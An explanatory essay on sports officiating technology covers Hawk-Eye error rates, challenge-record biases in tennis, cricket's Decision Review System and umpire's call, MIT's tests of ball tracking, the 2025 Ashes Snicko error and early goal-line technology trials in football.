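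Stuart Miller, who ran the ITF's technical department, accepted that every measuring device makes errors. He told Lippe and Kerschbaumer that Hawk-Eye was meant to give players the best chance of a correct call. He supported educating the public about science, but was not convinced that tennis should use Hawk-Eye for that.

Others doubted that the public needed the lesson. *Technology Aids in Referee Decision Making* (2013), a blog post, points out that line judges' calls never came with error statistics either. Its author thought sports fans probably understood uncertainty well, as studies had found people did with weather forecasts, and asked for evidence that the graphics did harm. The challenge is fair, because Collins and Evans offered little evidence beyond their encounters with professors. But people who hear a forecast of rain can see the next day whether it rained. Tennis viewers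 rarely find out where the ball landed, especially if the broadcaster shows only the graphic, so they have no similar way to learn how often Hawk-Eye is wrong.

### Should the machine copy human mistakes?

Hawkins explained the Wimbledon call by saying that the ball had skidded. A fast ball can graze the back of the line, slide, and leave the ground well beyond it. He told Perrotta that television cameras took about a third as many frames a second as Hawk-Eye's, and that their replays tended to show the ball as it left the ground. Viewers would therefore see the ball as out even though it had touched the line.

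Collins and Evans accepted that this might be true, but argued that the ball should still have been out. Their "Automated Decision Principle" was that machines should "reproduce human systematic error while minimizing random error", and should report how confident they are. A line judge who blinks makes a random error, which nobody wants to keep. But if every judge had always called skidding balls out, players had learned to play by that rule, and a machine that called them in would change the game and make professional tennis different from tennis in the park.

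To apply this, the system would ignore contact with a thin strip along the outside of the line. The strip would be wider for fast drives than for lobs, and the authorities could set its width by using high-speed cameras to find out which balls human judges call out. Some balls would still be too close for the system to judge reliably. If its confidence in a call was below, say, 99%, officials could always call the ball in, always call it out, decide at random, keep the umpire's call or replay the point. With a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, confidence would be below 99% for balls within about 10 mm of the edge on either side. Collins and Evans cite a sample of 1,380 challenges in which roughly a quarter of the balls were that close, so the replay option would have meant replaying a lot of points.

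Collins later made a broader argument about the purpose of review. In *This is not a penalty!* (2020), he describes refereeing as a matter of justice and exact accuracy as an illusion. Slow-motion replays had shown television viewers striking mistakes that officials could not see, and he thought officials should have the same replays so that they could correct them. Beyond that, he thought a decision did not have to be exact as long as viewers did not feel that they could easily have done better. *How should referees use technology in football?* (2010) reports an earlier version of this view, in which technology should prevent errors that are "obvious to all" and the referee's judgement should remain paramount. In Cardiff University's *Bad call*, which announced a book by Collins, Robert Evans and Christopher Higgins, Evans said more bluntly that what mattered in sport was what the human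 eye sees.

By 2019 Collins had reduced this to two aims, justice and continuity, and a rule he called "right if not wrong". Continuity means keeping the game with technology as close as possible to the game without it. Under the rule, the on-field official makes every decision, and it stands unless a review quickly shows it was clearly wrong. Cricket already did something similar by leaving calls in ball tracking's doubtful zone to the umpire. A paper listed in Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* is subtitled "why cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly".

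The rule makes a system easier to validate, because a reviewer needs to recognise only clear mistakes. But someone has to decide which mistakes count as clear, and that requires the error data that Collins and Evans could not get. Collins suggested a margin of about 3 mm for tennis but admitted he had almost no data. If the errors had a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, a reading exactly 3 mm from the edge would be right only 75% of the time, far below 99%.

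### The skidding ball

The skidding ball is a good test of Collins's position because it separates his two complaints. Suppose Hawk-Eye makes no errors and shows that a hard drive touched the back edge of the baseline before skidding, but the players, the umpire and everyone watching on television saw it land out. Collins would call the ball out. Nobody would feel cheated, and people have always called such balls out in matches without the technology.

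The obvious objection is that a ball that touches the line is in. The player who hit it won the point under the rules, but lost it because nobody could see what happened. If she doesn't feel robbed, that is only because she doesn't know. Collins answers by following philosophers who hold that a term's meaning lies in how people use it. On this view, "touching the line" has for more than a century meant what officials and players could see, and people agreed to play by the rule without using high-speed cameras.

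His own account of television replays makes this answer hard to defend. He says that referees' mistakes came to feel unjust when viewers got a better view than the referee. The same could happen with skidding balls. Collins and Evans describe high-speed pictures on Hawk-Eye's website that seemed to show a ball touching the line, although it looked out to the naked eye. If broadcasters showed such pictures after every close call, viewers would see the touch and feel that an "out" call was unjust. Identical bounces would then be out one year and in the next, depending on what the broadcaster chose to show. A tournament could keep its calls "just" by withholding the pictures, which is close to what Collins and Evans had complained about at the Australian Open.

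Collins also gives an example that counts against his own argument. In curling, players slide heavy stones towards a target, and a stone counts if any part of it is over the outer ring. When officials cannot tell by eye, they swing a fixed-length rod around the centre of the target to see whether it touches the stone. Collins does not object to this, partly because a stone gains nothing by being further over the ring. He contrasts it with offside in football, where a player who is further offside gains a bigger advantage. Tennis looks more like curling in this respect, since a ball that lands 1 mm in wins the same point as one that lands a metre in.

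Everybody can see the rod touch the stone, but nobody outside the company can check the calculation that produces the mark in Hawk-Eye's graphic. That is a stronger reason to publish the errors and show the replay next to the graphic than to call a ball out when it touched the line.

The case for continuity also depends on the factual claim that human judges consistently call skidding balls out. If some judges call them out and others call them in, the machine has no settled human practice to copy, and the variation is just more random error. Collins and Evans took the claim largely from Hawk-Eye's website and hedged it with "let us suppose".

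## What challenge records show about human judges, and what they hide

Collins and Evans could only speculate about how line judges call skidding balls, but by then the challenge system was producing records of officials' mistakes. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) reports that umpires noted the original call, Hawk-Eye's verdict and the ball's distance from the line for every challenge. We can learn a lot from these records about how well people see a bounce, but much less about how often officials are wrong, because the records leave out every call that no player disputed.

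### How well people see a bounce

George Mather, a psychologist at the University of Sussex who studies how people see motion, realised that tennis challenges could serve as a perception experiment. His *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008) analyses 1,473 challenges by 246 players. The challenges came from 15 tournaments in 2006 and 2007, according to the University of Sussex's *Science uncovers the ins and outs of tennis line calls* (2008). About 94% of the balls landed within 100 mm of a line. Hawk-Eye's reading matched the official's call in 61% of the challenges and the player's in the rest.

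Dolgin's *Game, set, matching umpire calls in tennis* describes the computer model that Mather built to explain this pattern. In the model, a ball lands at a known place, and a simulated line judge and player each see it slightly off, by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. If they disagree on whether it was in, the player challenges and the true position decides the call; otherwise play continues. The model's results closely matched the real challenges, although it included no bias, bad temper or gamesmanship.

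Mather put people's uncertainty about the position of the bounce at less than 40 mm, little more than half the width of the ball. Line judges were more reliable than players, and both found the baselines and service lines harder to judge than the side and centre lines. The model can't explain all the variation in challenges, since one top-ten player made seven in the 15 tournaments and another made 52, though one may have played more matches.

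Mather also estimated that officials miscalled nearly one in 12 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, according to *How Accurate is the Human Eye?* (2008), a blog post that reprints a news report. He presumably used the model for this, because the challenge sheets don't show how many close balls went unchallenged.

### Why upheld challenges are not an error rate

Estimating the error rate from challenges requires the model because players choose to challenge the calls that looked wrong, so the share they win may not match the error rate on all close calls. *Officials Are Human Too* (2017), a blog post by one of the researchers behind a study of more than 1,000 challenges, infers an error rate directly from that share. It reports that players won over a third of the challenges and says this suggests "an error rate as high as 30%" on close calls.

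Suppose officials make 1,000 close calls and get 100 of them wrong. Players challenge half of the wrong calls and a tenth of the right ones, which makes 50 + 90 = 140 challenges. Hawk-Eye upholds 50 of these, or 36%, although the officials' error rate is only 10%. The other 50 mistakes stand undetected.

Much better or worse officials could have produced the same record:

| Wrong calls in 1,000 | Share of wrong calls challenged | Share of right calls challenged | Challenges | Upheld |
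|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 9.6% | 140 | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | 10% | 140 | 50 |
| 200 | 25% | 11.3% | 140 | 50 |

Almog and colleagues could count the mistakes that nobody challenged, because Hawk-Eye stored the position of every bounce. At tournaments where players could challenge, officials made 14,190 calls on balls within 100 mm of a line and, by Hawk-Eye's readings, got 1,769 (12.5%) wrong. Challenges corrected 489 of these mistakes, and the other 1,280 stood. Players won 38% of their challenges in the dataset compiled by Abramitzky and colleagues, from which Almog's team took its challenge records. Using that 38% as the error rate on close calls would have overstated it about threefold.

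The share of challenges upheld also depends on how readily players challenge. Abramitzky and colleagues found that players win a smaller share of their challenges on important points, and concluded that players challenge more readily on those points but too little overall. If coaches persuaded them to challenge more, the share upheld would probably fall, and officials would seem to have improved even if their calls were no better.

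A high success rate also doesn't mean that challenges catch most of the mistakes. Players won a larger share of their challenges to "out" calls than to "in" calls, but in Almog and colleagues' data, challenges corrected only 22% of the wrong "out" calls, compared with 34% of the wrong "in" calls.

### Correcting for the cases nobody checked

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy shows whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above some threshold. Nearly all the men who have biopsies have therefore tested positive, so a study of only those men will overestimate the test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains.

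Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes. For each test result, researchers take the proportion with the disease among the patients doctors checked and apply it to the patients doctors did not check. If *N* men have a given result, and doctors biopsy *n* of them and find *d* cancers, the estimated number of cancers among the *N* men is *N* × *d*/*n*.

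Suppose 200 men test positive and 800 test negative. Doctors biopsy 150 of the positives and find 60 cancers, and biopsy 40 of the negatives and find two. Among the men with biopsies, the test was positive for 60 of the 62 with cancer, a sensitivity of 97%, and negative for 38 of the 128 without it, a specificity of 30%. The correction gives estimates of 80 cancers among all 200 positives and 40 among all 800 negatives, so sensitivity falls to 67% and specificity rises to 86%.

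The two cancers found among the negatives now stand for 40. If the doctors had found one instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 80%, and if they had found three, 57%. The method therefore does badly when a study contains few false negatives.

The correction also assumes that, among men with the same test result, those who have a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who don't. Tennis players violate the equivalent assumption whenever they challenge a call because they saw the ball land on the other side of the line. In the example of 1,000 close calls, applying the 36% to the unchallenged calls would give an estimate of 357 mistakes instead of 100. Grouping the calls by line and shot speed might help a little, but the sheets don't record what the player saw.

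Random checking solves this. Suppose that a reviewer picks 100 of the 860 unchallenged calls by lottery and looks up Hawk-Eye's readings. Since 50 of the 860 are wrong, the reviewer will find about six mistakes. That suggests about 52 among all the unchallenged calls, or 102 in total. The estimate is rough, because six mistakes in 100 calls would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 2% and 13%, so the total could be anywhere from 70 to 160. But that range contains the right answer and is nowhere near 357, and checking more calls would narrow it. (People who review only the AI transcripts that a monitor flags have the same blind spot.)

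Whitney, Wurnitsch and colleagues (2008), in *Perceptual mislocalization of bouncing balls by professional tennis referees*, ran this kind of check on recordings from Wimbledon in 2007. According to UC Davis' *In or Out?*, they took 4,457 points at random, and three trained observers examined every ball that landed on or near a line. In 84% of the 83 wrong calls, officials called the ball out when it was in. The researchers had expected this because the brain makes up for its own delay by predicting where a moving object will go, so a ball can seem to land further along than it did.

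Mather had found no evidence of such a bias. In Almog and colleagues' counts from before players could challenge, 60% of the mistakes were good balls called out, which falls between the other two results. The results may differ partly because Whitney and colleagues relied on people watching recordings, while the other two studies relied on Hawk-Eye.

### Before and after officials could be overruled

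Hawk-Eye was recording bounces at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare 109 matches at seven tournaments without challenges to 589 matches at 28 tournaments that allowed them.

Hawk-Eye's data didn't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. If a ball landed out but at least three more strokes followed, the officials had treated it as in. If a first serve landed in and a second serve followed, they had called the first one out. A successful challenge changes what happens next, so the researchers matched challenges from the challenge sheets to points to recover the original calls. When they checked this against video of 43 matches, they had matched 136 of 144 challenges to the right point.

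Almog and colleagues found that before challenges, officials got 13.9% of balls within 100 mm wrong, well above Mather's one in 12. Most of the gap comes from balls farther from the line. If balls land evenly around a line and a judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 21 mm, the judge will miscall about 8% of balls within 100 mm, as Mather estimated, and 32% of those within 20 mm. The study found 32% to 33% within 20 mm. Between 20 and 100 mm, the curve predicts about 2%, but the study found 8% to 9%. Officials may sometimes have lost concentration or had their view blocked, which the bell curve doesn't account for. Some of these mistakes may also have been correct calls that the researchers reconstructed wrongly, which would distort the error rate more where real mistakes are rare.

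Officials did not become clearly more or less accurate once players could challenge them. Their error rate on balls landing within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower after adjusting for the ball's position and speed, the score and the type of match, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that an earlier version of the study, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, found that mistakes fell by 8%. The estimate has hardly changed, since 1.1 points is about 8% of the error rate before challenges, but the current version claims only that there is no evidence that accuracy got worse.

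The mix of mistakes changed more clearly. Officials had wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and this share rose by 8.6 percentage points. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points on balls up to 20 mm in, and by 7.7 points on those 20 to 40 mm in. The change outside the line differed from the average change inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). In tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

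Mistakes that stood after corrections fell from 13.9 to 9.0 per 100 close calls. Nearly all of the drop came from wrong "out" calls and from "in" calls that players successfully challenged, so how much of an improvement this was depends on which mistakes matter more.

### Why officials called more balls in

Almog and colleagues suggest that being publicly overruled is worse for an umpire after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call. If a ball is wrongly called in during a rally and a player successfully challenges, that player wins the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether the challenger's opponent could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. That decision can start a second argument. *Officials Are Human Too* reports that expert coaches agreed with umpires on whether a ball was playable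 only about 75% of the time, and that umpires leaned towards a replay.

Challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls, so an official who only wanted to avoid being overruled had reason to call more balls out. On this explanation, leaning towards "in" makes sense only if officials find an overturned "out" call more than about 1.6 times as unpleasant as an overturned "in" call.

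After a reversal, officials tended to avoid the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed when they judged later balls within 20 mm of a line in the same match. Their response to each overturned "out" call was 8.9 percentage points larger than to each overturned "in" call. This fits the explanation, but it is not an experiment because players decide when to challenge.

Officials may instead have learned from reversals to call more balls in, since the data from before challenges suggest they had been calling too many good balls out. The share of balls within 20 mm of the line that they called in rose from 43% to 49%, and the change seems to have been gradual, as one would expect from learning. But learning alone should not have made them worse at anything, and their error rate on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points.

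A new instruction could also have caused the shift, but a leading official from the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether the shift came from learning, embarrassment or a wish to avoid awkward rulings.

### What Hawk-Eye's own errors do to the results

Almog and colleagues counted a call as a mistake whenever it disagreed with Hawk-Eye. If balls land evenly around the line, Hawk-Eye's average error of 3.6 mm will put about 9% of the balls within 20 mm of the line on the wrong side. If these errors are random, they would add only about one percentage point, at most, to the officials' measured error rate on those balls. Most of the balls Hawk-Eye gets wrong landed within a few millimetres of the line's edge, where officials were almost guessing, and a guess is about as likely to match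 a wrong answer as a right one.

A systematic error could distort the comparison more. If officials' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 21 to 35 mm, the rise from 43% to 49% equals an outward shift of only about 4 to 6 mm in their imaginary line. If Hawk-Eye had placed balls that much further in before challenges were introduced than it did afterwards, officials would seem to have changed even if they hadn't.

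Six of the seven tournaments without challenges took place in 2005, five of them before the ITF approved Hawk-Eye that October. Its readings for individual lines had been inconsistent in the July tests. There is no evidence that its readings later shifted. Errors could have produced this result only if they went mostly the same way across many lines and courts. The comparisons within matches avoid most of this problem because they don't depend on readings from 2005. Filming about a hundred bounces at each tournament with a high-speed camera would probably have settled the question.

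## Cricket's review system, 2008 to 2026: leaving the doubtful zone to the umpire

Cricket uses ball tracking to help judge where a ball would have gone, which is harder than judging whether it landed in or out. A bowler tries to hit the wicket, three upright stumps with two small bails on top, and the batter defends it with the bat. The rules stop the batter from simply using a leg instead. The blog post *It might not be cricket, but it is cricket* (adam, 2013) explains that a batter is out "leg before wicket", or lbw, if the ball hits the body before or instead of the bat and the umpire thinks it would otherwise have hit the stumps.

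An lbw decision depends on whether the ball would have hit the stumps if the batter's leg had not stopped it, which no camera can film. In tennis, by contrast, the ball does touch the court somewhere, even if nobody can measure exactly where. The International Cricket Council (ICC), which governs the sport, tells officials in its playing conditions for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup to assume that the ball would have continued on the path it was following before it hit the batter. That assumption defines the question, but somebody still has to work out where the ball would have gone.

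The Decision Review System (DRS), first used in 2008, lets teams ask the third umpire, an off-field official, to check a decision using ball tracking. India's cricket board, the BCCI, rejected the system for most of the next eight years, mainly because it did not trust the ball's predicted path.

### Predicting the last few metres

A ball can change direction when it bounces, so the software depends heavily on what the cameras record between the bounce and the batter's pad. Suppose it has two positions 40 cm apart, the first 2 mm too far left and the second 2 mm too far right. The predicted path then drifts another 4 mm to the right every 40 cm, so after another 2.5 m the predicted position is 27 mm too far right. If the two positions had been 2 m apart, the error would be only 7 mm.

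More positions help too. Suppose the software fits a straight line to *n* evenly spaced positions covering a length *L*, each with an independent random error of standard deviation *s*. At a distance *D* beyond the last position, the standard deviation of the prediction is

*s* × √[1/*n* + 12(*n* − 1)(*D* + *L*/2)² / (*n*(*n* + 1)*L*²)].

Hawk-Eye's cameras took 50 to 75 frames a second at the 2011 World Cup and 340 by 2016, according to *Why the BCCI changed its stance on DRS* (Gollapudi, 2016). This table applies the formula to both frame rates, for a ball moving at 30 metres a second after the bounce and an *s* of 2 mm.

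| Distance tracked after the bounce | Frames a second | Positions | Error with 1 m to go | Error with 2.5 m to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 75 | 6 | 2.5 mm | 4.3 mm |
| 2 m | 340 | 23 | 1.4 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 40 cm | 75 | 2 | 8.6 mm | 19 mm |
| 40 cm | 340 | 5 | 7.6 mm | 17 mm |

The faster cameras cut the error by more than 40% when they record 2 m of flight, but by only about 10% when they record 40 cm. The real software fits a curve and may also use information from the bounce, so its errors will differ from these. Extra frames also don't reduce some systematic errors. For example, if an operator includes a position recorded after the ball has brushed the pad, the predicted path will bend the wrong way.

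### What "umpire's call" means

Under the World Cup conditions, ball tracking shows the third umpire where the ball bounced, where it first hit the batter, and whether it would have hit the wicket. The last has three possible answers. This table shows what happens after each one if the ball meets all the other conditions for lbw.

| Predicted ball at the wicket | Category | If the umpire said "out" | If the umpire said "not out" |
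|---|---|---|---|
| Its centre is inside the wicket's outline | Hitting | Out | Out |
| It touches the wicket, but its centre is outside | Umpire's Call | Out | Not out |
| It does not touch the wicket | Missing | Not out | Not out |

A cricket ball is about 72 mm across, so "umpire's call" covers balls whose centres are up to about 36 mm outside the wicket. A similar margin applies to where the ball hits the batter. If the batter tried to play the ball, a "not out" changes to "out" only if the ball's centre was between the lines of the outer stumps at impact, and an "out" changes to "not out" only if the whole ball was outside them. No margin applies to where the ball bounces. The batter is not out if the ball's centre landed outside the stumps on the leg side (the side nearer the batter's legs in the normal stance).

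A further exception covers long predictions. Even if the reading is "Hitting", a "not out" stands when the ball hit the batter 3 m or more from the stumps. It also stands between 2.5 m and 3 m if the ball had travelled less than 40 cm since bouncing, which is about where the error in the last column of the first table is largest. And if the ball hit the batter before bouncing but would have bounced on the way to the stumps, the system gives no predicted height, and the umpire judges it. (A judge that declines to rule is said to abstain, and AI judges can do this too.)

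The third umpire must not answer in "likelihoods or probabilities". If the evidence does not settle the matter with a high degree of confidence, the third umpire reports that it is inconclusive and the original decision stands.

### One track, two verdicts

Suppose a ball bounces in line with the stumps, hits the pad in line, and is predicted to pass with its centre 10 mm outside the leg stump, so that it would overlap the stump by 26 mm. If the umpire said "out" and the batter asks for a review, the batter is out. If the umpire said "not out" and the fielding captain asks for a review, the batter stays in, although the track is identical.

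In 2021, Anil Kumble, a former India captain who chaired the ICC's cricket committee, defended leaving doubtful decisions to the umpire. In a statement published in The Daily Star's *ICC approves changes to DRS review*, he said that DRS existed to correct clear errors while keeping the umpire as the decision maker, "bearing in mind the element of prediction". On this view, the third umpire checks whether the on-field umpire made a clear mistake, so the result of a review can depend on the original decision. Collins and Evans preferred this approach to the one in tennis.

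The umpire's decision is also evidence about the ball, as the line call was in the 2007 Wimbledon final. Suppose the tracking gives a 60% chance that the ball would have hit the stumps, and umpires are twice as likely to be right as wrong, whether or not it would have hit. An "out" decision would raise the chance to 75% and a "not out" would lower it to 43%, so two balls with the same track could reasonably get different verdicts.

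But this argument justifies a much narrower margin than 36 mm. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 17 mm, the worst 340-frame figure in the table, a ball shown overlapping the stump by 26 mm has about a 94% chance of hitting. Taking the umpire's "not out" into account lowers that only to 88%. If the standard deviation is 2.5 mm, the same ball is almost certain to hit. A wide margin might still make sense as protection against systematic errors, but setting it sensibly would require knowing how large those errors are.

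The margin also lies entirely inside the wicket's edge. A ball predicted to miss by 1 mm is about as doubtful as one predicted to hit by 1 mm, but it counts as "Missing" and overturns an "out" decision. A review overturns a "not out" decision only when the error is fairly clear.

Many players disliked the rule. The Tribune's *Finally, BCCI says yes to DRS* reports that India's captain MS Dhoni called DRS the "umpires' decision justification system" in January 2016. The complaint is strongest when the cameras have tracked plenty of the ball's path and only a short distance is left to predict. The fielding side then loses a wicket that the evidence strongly supports, because of the umpire's opinion, which the review was supposed to check.

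### The margin changes

The ICC has since let the technology overturn more "not out" decisions. Until 2016, half the ball had to hit a zone between the centres of the two outer stumps. A rule change quoted in The Cricket Monthly widened the zone to the outside edges of those stumps. It took effect on 1 October 2016, according to ESPNcricinfo's *ICC approves changes to DRS playing conditions*.

In 2021 the ICC raised the top of the zone from the bottom of the bails to their top (Muthu, 2021, *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). According to the ICC, the zone has followed the actual outline of the stumps and bails since mid-2025.

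According to the BCCI's summary of the 2017 rules, a separate change means that a team no longer loses a review if the decision stands only because of "umpire's call". The 2026 World Cup conditions allow each team two unsuccessful reviews per innings, and reviews that fail only because of umpire's call do not count towards that limit.

The changes make it harder to judge umpires from the share of reviews that succeed. Chicago Booth's *How well do umpires make decisions* describes a study by Ram Shivakumar of 1,201 challenges in 126 matches from 2009 to 2014, in which about 26% of the challenged decisions were reversed. As in tennis, that share covers only challenged decisions, so it is not the error rate on all decisions. In cricket it also depends on the margin, and it would have risen after the 2016 change if umpires and players had behaved the same as before.

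### Why India refused

India first used DRS in a 2008 series against Sri Lanka, with Kumble as captain. According to Samiuddin in *ICC to review independent study to see if there is a fine-edge*, Kumble was not convinced by the tools or their accuracy, and his view became the board's position. India won the 2011 World Cup with DRS in use but continued to oppose it in series against individual countries. When India toured England later that year, DRS was available, but not for lbw decisions.

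The BCCI's main objections were that the predicted path was unreliable and that an operator could choose the wrong video frame for the moment when the ball hit the pad. It also pointed out that an operator might fail to track a delivery at all. Ian Taylor, who created Hawk-Eye's competitor Virtual Eye, also had doubts about using predictions to make decisions.

The ICC had already tested the technology's accuracy "as far as we could", its chief executive, David Richardson, said in NDTV's *ICC puts DRS technologies to the test*. But trouble with Hot Spot, an infrared system that looks for the heat left by a ball touching a bat, helped persuade the ICC to commission an independent assessment. In September 2014 Kumble, who has an engineering degree, and the ICC's general manager, Geoff Allardice, met engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ugra's *How India learnt to stop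 worrying and (sort of) love the DRS* (2016) describes the project that followed.

### What MIT tested

The engineers needed many faint touches of ball on bat, which are the hardest for sound systems to detect. Allardice said that people throwing balls and trying to edge them would have taken a week to produce enough, so the engineers built a swinging arm that could produce them repeatedly. They also attached vibration sensors to the bat to register each contact. According to ICC's *Q&A with Geoff Allardice on the Loughborough technology trial*, they compared the sensor records with the output of Ultra Edge, Hawk-Eye's system for matching sounds to video frames, using the sensors as the reference standard for these planted cases.

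To test ball tracking, the testers built a square frame containing laser beams and put it around the stumps. The lasers recorded the position of each ball that passed through, and an infrared camera recorded the heat mark where it had bounced. In April 2016 a fast bowler, a spinner and a bowling machine delivered 150 to 200 red, white and pink balls at a ground in Winchester. *We're looking for some direction on how DRS is to be used* (Gollapudi, 2016) reports that the testers compared Hawk-Eye's results with these measurements.

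This test leaves out the batter so that the ball's actual path can be measured. It assumes that the system predicts blocked balls as well as unblocked ones, which is reasonable only if testers withhold the last part of the flight from the software. Otherwise the software is tracking the ball to the stumps rather than predicting its path. An official told Gollapudi that the tests compared predictions with the paths of balls that nobody had intercepted.

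Recording the size of every error also makes better use of a small sample than counting wrong verdicts, since even a ball that misses the stumps by a long way provides a measurement. But the infrared camera covered only one patch of the pitch, at what cricketers call a good length, and Allardice said the bowlers had to land the ball on "a ten-cent piece". The tests may therefore have included few balls that bounced just in front of the batter, which are the hardest to predict. Two hundred balls were also too few to reveal much about rare operator mistakes. A mistake that happened once in 100 balls would have about a 13% chance of not appearing in the tests.

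The engineers presented their findings to the ICC's cricket committee in mid-2016. Samiuddin reported that the ICC was unlikely to publish them, and the accounts of the project give no average error or standard deviation for the predictions. The official who spoke to Gollapudi said only that the faster cameras had let the accuracy "tighten up significantly". Allardice said DRS had raised the share of correct decisions by 4 to 5 percentage points, but did not explain how the ICC decided which lbw decisions were correct. If the ICC used ball tracking to decide, the increase is not evidence that the tracking is accurate.

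### India changes its mind

On 21 October 2016 the BCCI agreed to trial DRS in that autumn's series against England. BCCI's *Green light for DRS in Ind-Eng Test series* (2016), which announced the decision, says Hawk-Eye had largely dealt with the board's concerns. Faster cameras had improved the predicted path, and Ultra Edge would help identify the frame in which the ball hit the pad. Hawk-Eye had also started to save images of every delivery, so an operator could go back to one the system had missed.

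The board said MIT had approved Ultra Edge and endorsed the improvements. Allardice had described the project more cautiously a few months earlier, saying the aim was to understand each technology's strengths and weaknesses, not to say "yes or no" to any of them.

The tests were probably not the only reason India agreed to use DRS. The Week's *Why India have finally agreed to use DRS against England* mentions umpiring mistakes in India's recent home series against New Zealand, the retirement of Sachin Tendulkar, who had reportedly opposed ball tracking, and the openness of the new captain, Virat Kohli. Kumble had also become India's coach and attended the Delhi meeting where the ICC and Hawk-Eye made their case. The board had trusted neither the suppliers nor their figures, but it now had test results from outsiders, and one of its own former critics had helped to arrange the tests.

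MIT's team recommended repeating the tests periodically. This would detect a system that had become less accurate, but not an operator's mistake during a match. In 2013, an operator error had already made Hot Spot unavailable for a decision against the England batter Jonathan Trott.

### The wrong microphone

On 17 December 2025, in the third match of the Ashes Test series between Australia and England, England appealed for a catch behind the wicket off Josh Tongue's bowling. The batter, Australia's Alex Carey, had scored 72. Umpire Ahsan Raza said "not out", and England asked for a review. The review used Snicko, which lines up sound from microphones at the stumps with video. According to SuperSport's *Snicko operator admits error that led to Carey's Ashes reprieve*, it showed a clear spike in the sound before the ball reached the bat. The third umpire, Chris Gaffaney, let the decision stand,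 and Carey went on to make 106.

Carey later said that he had hit the ball. BBG Sports, which owns Snicko, took full responsibility and said its operator "must have selected the incorrect stump mic". Sky Sports reports that the sound came from the microphone at the bowler's end, which put it out of sync with the pictures. The spike was early, but a microphone 20 m further away would pick up the sound about 0.06 seconds late, so distance alone does not explain the mismatch. Perhaps the system corrects the timing differently for each microphone.

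The company's explanation started from Carey's admission. If he had kept quiet, there would still have been a strange spike and an argument, but much less reason to blame the operator. A planted case could have revealed the problem without his admission. At Lord's in 2015, MIT's engineers checked that the sound of a ball hitting the middle of the bat appeared at the moment of contact. An operator could make the same check on every clean hit during a match.

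Match referee Jeff Crowe restored England's lost review, according to Particle.news' *Starc Urges ICC to Fund a Single DRS Provider After Adelaide Snicko*, but Carey's additional 34 runs stood. Wisden's *Alex Carey gets a reprieve from Snicko during his maiden Test century* says BBG planned to take steps to prevent a repeat. The two countries' boards planned to lobby the ICC for standard technology, because the host broadcaster usually chose and paid for the system used.

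The next day England's Jamie Smith was given out caught behind after another disputed Snicko reading, as RNZ's *'Snicko' technology under fire again in Ashes test* (2025) reports. The Australian bowler Mitchell Starc said that Snicko "needs to be sacked", but it remained in use for the rest of the series. Mint's *Ben Stokes out or not out* describes another dispute in Sydney in January, over a spike that appeared a couple of frames after the ball had passed the bat. Neither dispute was settled by an admission.

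The ICC's conditions for the 2026 T20 World Cup name UltraEdge as the only approved sound-based system, though they allow others that meet the ICC's standards. In October 2026, the ICC approved another, Virtual Eye's Sonic, for India's tour of New Zealand. Rediff's *India-New Zealand series to debut DRS's new 'Sonic' technology* (2026) reports that Sonic went through testing and independent assessment, with the BCCI's support, and that the approval covered only that series.

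## Football and baseball, 2012 to 2026: rewriting a rule so that a machine can apply it

Cricket left its closest decisions to the umpire, but football made no such exception when it introduced goal-line technology, the first machine it officially adopted. When the system signals that the ball is in, the referee normally awards the goal, however close it was. Football's scoring rule was already exact enough for this, because it requires the whole ball to cross the goal line between the posts and under the crossbar. Football's offside rule and baseball's strike zone were less exact, and officials had to settle details that had hardly mattered while a person made the call.

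### Why football changed its mind

*Goal-line technology entering play?* (Thomas, 2012) reports that FIFA, football's world governing body, tested goal-line systems at tournaments in Peru in 2005 and Japan in 2007 and dismissed them as not accurate enough. The Premier League, England's top division, ran trials with Hawk-Eye from 2006. But the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the rules, ruled out all such technology in March 2008, according to the Premier League's *The history of goalline technology* (2013).

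This changed after officials failed to award two goals. At the 2010 World Cup, a shot by England's Frank Lampard against Germany crossed the line and came out again, but the officials did not give the goal. FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, then said FIFA would look at the technology again. In June 2012, officials at the European Championship missed a goal by Ukraine against England, and Blatter called the technology "no longer an alternative but a necessity". IFAB approved it on 5 July.

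Television viewers could clearly see that Lampard had scored, just as they could see in 2004 that the calls against Serena Williams were wrong. Collins has argued that an official with a replay could have corrected such mistakes without any new measuring system. FIFA's *Goal-Line Technology*, a guide for competition organisers, says, however, that a camera at the wrong angle can mislead. If a camera is 5 degrees off the plane of the goal, a ball 2 m in front of the far post will appear about 17 cm out of place against it. An ordinary camera can also miss a ball that stays behind the line for only a few milliseconds. Neither problem applies to Lampard's shot, but as in tennis, an obvious mistake led to a system for calls that a replay can't settle.

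### Planted goals

Nine companies entered the tests in 2011, and one dropped out before they began. Empa, a Swiss materials research institute, carried them out under the rules in FIFA's *Goal-line technology (GLT) specifications* (2011). The first phase had three main parts:

- Testers shot balls into an empty net, past the posts and into the side netting. The system had to get every one right.
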